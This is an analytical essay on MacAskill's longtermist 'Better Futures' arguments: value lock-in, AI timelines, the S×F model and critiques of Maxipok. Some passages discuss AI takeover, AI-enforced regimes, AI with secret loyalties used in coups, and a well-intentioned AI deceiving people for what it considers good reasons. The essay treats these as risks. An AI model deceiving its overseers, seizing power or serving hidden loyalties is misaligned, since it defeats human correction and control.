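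In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably believe that any action available to us now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. If the chain of causes leading from an action has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is below 1 in 10^1,000,000. He then makes a more favourable assumption, granting a 1 per cent chance that humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values over the next 10,000 years, followed by only a 1 per cent risk per million years that something undoes the achievement. The achievement would then have only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

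That assumes a constant hazard, though it sounds generous. If each term is instead twice as long as the last and carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 25 per cent. Schwitzgebel made a similar assumption of constant risk in an earlier blog post, where he argued that humanity could not survive a risk of 1 in 100 per century for a million years. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) replies to that post. The arithmetic is right in each case, but it cannot show that the risk will stay constant.

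He does offer a reason to doubt that it would fall. A rigid system of government might be unable to cope with problems its designers had not foreseen. He also thinks it unlikely that we could bind future generations to our values for ever if they have the creativity and intelligence that longtermists presumably want to preserve. A dictator could avoid this difficulty by designing subjects who never wanted to rebel, but anyone hoping to lock in a free and curious society could not. Bad futures may therefore be easier to make permanent than good ones. MacAskill partly answers this by suggesting that the values that persist could include a method for reflecting and changing. This might work, but the more a society can change, the harder it is to predict where it will end up.

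A small annual risk that no ruler could reduce would also be enough to end a regime eventually. At one chance in a million per year, the regime would have essentially no chance of lasting a billion years, however well it dealt with every other threat. An undetected flaw in the goals of the AGI enforcing the regime would count as such a risk, but a disaster that ended civilisation would not, because MacAskill measures persistence against civilisation's lifetime.

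Schwitzgebel also argues that infinitely many later effects, good and bad, might swamp any finite benefit, and that we cannot tell which actions would help. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into cutting existential risk from 2 per cent per century to 1.9 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. His point is that such stories are easy to invent and hard to evaluate. This is a problem for long chains of speculation, but it has less force against the claim that a sadist's permanent rule would be worse than a democracy's, because the outcome would follow fairly directly from what the ruler wanted.

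### Whether anyone would use the chance

MacAskill's evidence that someone would try to lock in their values is that many rulers have suppressed rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people. These cases are good evidence of motive, which is all MacAskill needs from them, because his case for success depends on the new technology. They are poor evidence of success, since Mary's restoration of Catholicism barely outlived her.

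He also thinks the incentives would grow stronger. During an intelligence explosion, governments would have good reason to build surveillance systems, if only to stop people from making biological weapons, and could then use the same systems to stay in power. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to preserve the social order as well as an ideological one. Even people with decent values might think it reckless to leave the future open, since fascists might take over later.

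All this makes attempts likely. It is less clear whether any would succeed, because everyone else would have the same incentive to prevent it. Success seems to depend on whether one group gets far enough ahead of the others.

### Why soon

MacAskill was once known for resisting the idea that the present is uniquely important. In his paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, he argued that if the future is very long, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people alive now were the most influential who will ever live. He also thought later generations might use resources better because they would know more.

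He has not formally withdrawn that argument, but it fits awkwardly with his 2025 estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. If that is right, at most two later centuries could be expected to reduce the variance by as much. An early lock-in would also make the coincidence less surprising, since it would leave later generations with little to decide. The biggest change in his views since 2022 seems to be how soon he expects human-level AI.

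In the August 2025 essay, he cited forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Earlier in 2026, the median date on Metaculus was February 2033, with a 75 per cent chance by June 2041. A more recent copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives a median of April 2030.

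Some specialists expect it sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The arrival of AGI would not itself lock anything in, but MacAskill thinks advanced AI will more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and he expects that growth to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. That country or alliance would probably act to protect its position.

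In *Beyond Existential Risk*, his latest statement, MacAskill and Assadi concentrate on two mechanisms: AGI-enforced institutions and the allocation of star systems. They consider lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. The comparison alone doesn't require lock-in to be very likely, because MacAskill's 2022 estimate of the risk to civilisation's survival was small.

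They add that anyone who still thinks only extinction has lasting effects should aim only to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, a rule they call Max-PS. This rule would give little reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI takeover would not end that civilisation.

The forecasts are much stronger evidence that AGI will come soon than that its effects will last. Even if AGI arrived by 2030, the world's values might stay open to change for centuries if several powers developed it at about the same time and none could dominate the others.

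## Whether improving the future matters as much as surviving

Even if some effects other than extinction last, people who want to help the long run must still choose between improving the future and ensuring that humanity survives. MacAskill's case for improving the future starts from a simple model, which he and the economist Philip Trammell present in a supplement to *Better Futures* (2025).

### The model

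*Better Futures* measures value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0, and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, scores 1. Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future that scores below about 0.001. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

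The model leaves out the risk of catastrophe in later centuries. When JackM raised this in a comment on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work equally. That is right if neither kind of work changes the later risks.

In MacAskill's example, Surviving (S) is 80 per cent and Flourishing (F) is 10 per cent, so the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Perfecting Flourishing would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk. In general, the gain from perfecting Flourishing is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S) times the gain from removing all the risk. The second row below is an extra case for pessimists,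 and the other figures come from *Better Futures*.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival (points) | Gain from perfect Flourishing (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, objected that nobody who examines the risk from AI in detail can put it below 10 per cent. MacAskill had put the risk at a little under 20 per cent when he posted *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* on LessWrong. The argument would still hold if the risk were much higher, since Flourishing has the greater scale whenever S is higher than F. It is much more vulnerable to a high estimate of F.

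In two of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, argue that F is low. They compare reaching a great future to sailing for a small, remote island. A civilisation could get most things right and still lose most of the possible value through one mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or wasting the resources of other star systems. People also may not aim for a great future, because they might never agree on the right moral view, or might agree but not care enough to act on it. Trade between those who care and everyone else could save much of the value, but some groups might use threats that destroy it.

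This is counterintuitive, because a free and peaceful society of a hundred billion very happy people sounds close to ideal, yet MacAskill thinks it might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Moorhouse adds in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that such a world would not be bleak, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good so far. The low estimate depends on value continuing to grow as civilisation uses more resources. If value levelled off near that of the happy society, F could be quite high.

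In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to level off, even if goodness does. A hell ten times larger seems roughly ten times worse. With about 10²² star systems within reach, the badness of the worst futures would then so far exceed the goodness of the best that even a minuscule chance of them would make survival worse than extinction in expectation. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends putting survival first by appealing to a ceiling on value, though it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

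MacAskill and Trammell also argue that preventing catastrophe is worth less than the model implies, because worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F is 10 per cent on average, but anyone who has just averted a catastrophe is 95 per cent likely to be in the badly run world, and should expect F to be only 1.9 per cent. A commenter, Larks, replied that competition drives both AI risk and much human progress, so the most endangered worlds might also be promising ones. MacAskill doubted that the benefits of competition would carry over to a world with AGI, but he called his own argument "a bit of a throwaway", and the case for Flourishing is stronger without it.

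### From scale to priorities

Effective altruists often compare problems by multiplying their scale, neglectedness and tractability. MacAskill and Trammell think Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving. (The example above gives 36, but an S of 85 per cent and an F of 5 per cent would give 108.) They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They suggest that these two factors cancel, in which case extra work on Flourishing would do about 100 times as much good as extra work on Surviving. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as Surviving.

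Their caution comes mostly from tractability, which they consider the least certain of the three:

- Few people care about the far future, so campaigners have little hidden demand to draw on. Some reforms, such as rights for AIs, might also go against the interests of people alive now.
- One foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about AI rights or space usually require governments to agree.
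- Some of the problems will arise only late in an intelligence explosion. AI systems may do most of the work on them by then, and early human efforts could prove irrelevant.
- New fields take years to build. MacAskill and Trammell wrote that the most neglected areas look better if AGI is at least three years away, which is longer than Lifland and his colleagues now expect AI to need to replace a company's researchers.

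The history of work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens encourages them most. A decade ago they thought work on AI takeover was nearly hopeless, but it became tractable because people did the basic research and founded organisations.

Their modest conclusion also makes more sense if "100 times" applies only to the first people who take up the work. In discussing tractability, the supplement assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. The advantage of working on a neglected problem therefore shrinks as resources are added. If Flourishing has 100 times the scale of Surviving but is 10 to 100 times less tractable, then with equal resources on both sides, the next pound spent on Flourishing would do between 1 and 10 times as much good as a pound spent on Surviving. The best overall split would give Flourishing between half and about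 nine-tenths of the total. MacAskill and Trammell don't make this argument themselves.

A more serious problem is that the estimates cover different things. The scale figure covers everything that could go wrong with a surviving civilisation. The neglectedness figure fits only some of those problems, such as who should own distant stars, and not others, such as dictatorship, which plenty of people already work to prevent. Suppose F is 10 per cent because civilisation falls short in several independent ways, and someone fixes one that was halving its value. F doubles to 20 per cent, and the future's expected value rises by 8 points, which is four times the gain from removing all risk to survival but much less than 36 times. Fixing a flaw that reduced the future's value by only a hundredth would do about a twenty-fifth as much good as removing all the risk. The case for any particular project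 therefore needs its own estimate of scale, and the essays rarely give one.

The neglectedness estimate is shaky. The US government values a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill and Trammell expect some of this demand to turn into spending as the dangers become obvious, but they see nothing comparable for Flourishing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to MacAskill that people routinely fail to act on dangers that require foresight, and that they spend more on sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone. MacAskill answered that most people badly want not to die in the next ten years, so the risk could be high only if many of them were failing to pursue their own interests. Shah doubted that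 this explained the neglect of ageing research. He mostly agreed that a high risk implied such failures, but he thought they were common where foresight is needed, and added that a group can fail even when most of its members behave rationally. If he is right, survival could stay neglected for longer than MacAskill expects.

Flourishing may also be attracting more attention, at least among longtermists. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a significant shift in focus from extinction towards other risks from AI. She is unsure how much to infer from this shift, since its causes may be partly sociological.

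### Delaying lock-in and steering it

One argument for putting survival first is that wiser successors could work on Flourishing. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, this "punt till later" argument is generally overstated and holds only for problems that will get enough attention later. Waiting is a good plan if nothing important gets settled in the meantime, so the case for acting now depends on lock-in happening early.

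In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists possible actions. Some would delay lock-in, and others would try to improve whatever gets locked in. He warns that he has not vetted them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

One way to delay it is to put reauthorisation clauses in major new laws and institutions, so that they expire unless renewed. The period might be 20 years, or the time it takes AI systems to do a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join. The idea is sensible and easy to adopt, but it restrains only people who obey the law, and a government with an AGI-run army could renew its own powers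 whenever they expired.

MacAskill would also limit claims on resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that seized most of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. He suggests bans, or rules that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause could pass with little pushback, since hardly anyone takes the subject seriously yet. Enforcing it would be much harder. Moorhouse, who works on space at Forethought, agrees that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but thinks other policies might help. He does not think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause. If the two proposals were combined, a temporary ban on claiming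 star systems might also expire just as the first ships were ready to leave.

The most far-reaching proposal for steering the future concerns the values of AI systems. Developers can aim for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, or for value-alignment, meaning that it has the goal of doing good. MacAskill wants more emphasis on value-alignment. Leaders will probably rely on AI advice during an intelligence explosion, and he would prefer their advisers to have some moral character. If AI took over anyway, systems that cared about people might leave us the Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

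MacAskill admits that giving AI a vision of the good may conflict with safety. In a recent interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that an AI without one might be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this "a great argument" and said he wasn't sure whether it worked. An AI trained to have no goals might pick up bad ones from the human writing it learned from, or take on the character of someone who obeys any order. But any scheming by such an AI would be an obvious warning sign, whereas an AI with good intentions might deceive people for what it considered good reasons. MacAskill thinks only experiments can settle which kind is safer.

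The fourth proposal is to prevent coups that use AI. A leader might control AI systems loyal only to him, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limit even senior executives' access. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. This proposal seems the most promising of the four, because companies can start now and most people already oppose coups. It is also the hardest to classify as either improving the future or surviving, since a coup that led to a nearly worthless future would count as a failure to survive.

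MacAskill's own theory complicates even this advice. He told Larks that he felt "really torn" about centralisation, although his instincts are strongly liberal. If a great future requires success on ten separate issues, each with even odds, the chance that independent decisions will all be right is about one in a thousand. A single ruler whose judgement was either good on everything or bad on everything would succeed half the time. This is no reason to want a dictator, particularly as MacAskill expects the people who seize such power to be unusually bad, but it shows how easily a small change in assumptions can reverse a recommendation. Ben West, another commenter, made a similar point about rights for digital beings, which might protect them from harm but leave humans vastly outnumbered. He thought preventing extinction was often among the most reliable ways to help.

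### The case against Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that causes extinction or permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following this rule can do harm.

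They compare each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Write P₀ and K₀ for the baseline, and P₁ and K₁ for the action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action changes expected value by:

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. In their example, governments consider forming a strong world government to stop terrorists from using bioweapons. The world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If K₀ is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The total is −0.04, but under Maxipok the governments should still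 form the world government.

The example proves that the rule can fail, but not that it often does. The result would reverse if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. The result also depends on the damage being permanent. If the authoritarian system had only a one-in-five chance of lasting, and otherwise had no long-term effect, the expected loss would be 1 per cent and the two options would be equally good.

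Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, possible futures cluster at near-zero value or at one high value, with little between. If it were true, Maxipok would be a much safer guide, because we could do little except move probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never learn what was good, or might learn it and not care. They also reject the defence that value has a low ceiling, for the reasons above.

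MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about a third defence, which holds that the best uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But in their informal polls, most people would not accept a 50 per cent chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

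Even if that third defence is correct, resources might be divided between groups. Suppose one group holds 30 per cent of the star systems and uses them in the best possible way, while everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future would then be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum, and a different split could have made it worth 20 or 40 per cent. Slightly enlarging the first group's share would therefore improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

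One reader objected that division might support Dichotomy. If there were a thousand independent groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of using its resources well, the share of resources used well would nearly always fall between 8 and 12 per cent, and nobody could do much to change it. The objection is a good one if the groups are independent, but they might not be. They could all inherit the moral ideas or AI advisers that were common when settlement began, and people today could influence those.

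Another reader thought that MacAskill and Assadi had argued against too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always giving the right answer, unless people would do better with a different one. MacAskill and Assadi do call it a rule of thumb, but the version they refute is a precise claim about all the highest-stakes decisions. They suggest instead working on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. That is harder to apply and probably harder to agree on, since rival governments might all promise not to end the world long before they agreed on which values should shape it.

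The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures lose more than 90 per cent of those futures' value. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. MacAskill's estimate of F makes this hard to dismiss, because if surviving civilisations achieve on average less than 10 per cent of what they could, many of them have arguably suffered the drastic loss of potential that Bostrom described. *Better Futures* avoids this result by counting only futures of almost no value as failures to survive, which MacAskill and Trammell say is how people use the term in practice. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. It is clearest for modest, permanent losses like the world government's 5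 per cent. The enormous gains in the S × F model come mostly from avoiding losses that a follower of Maxipok could also try to prevent.
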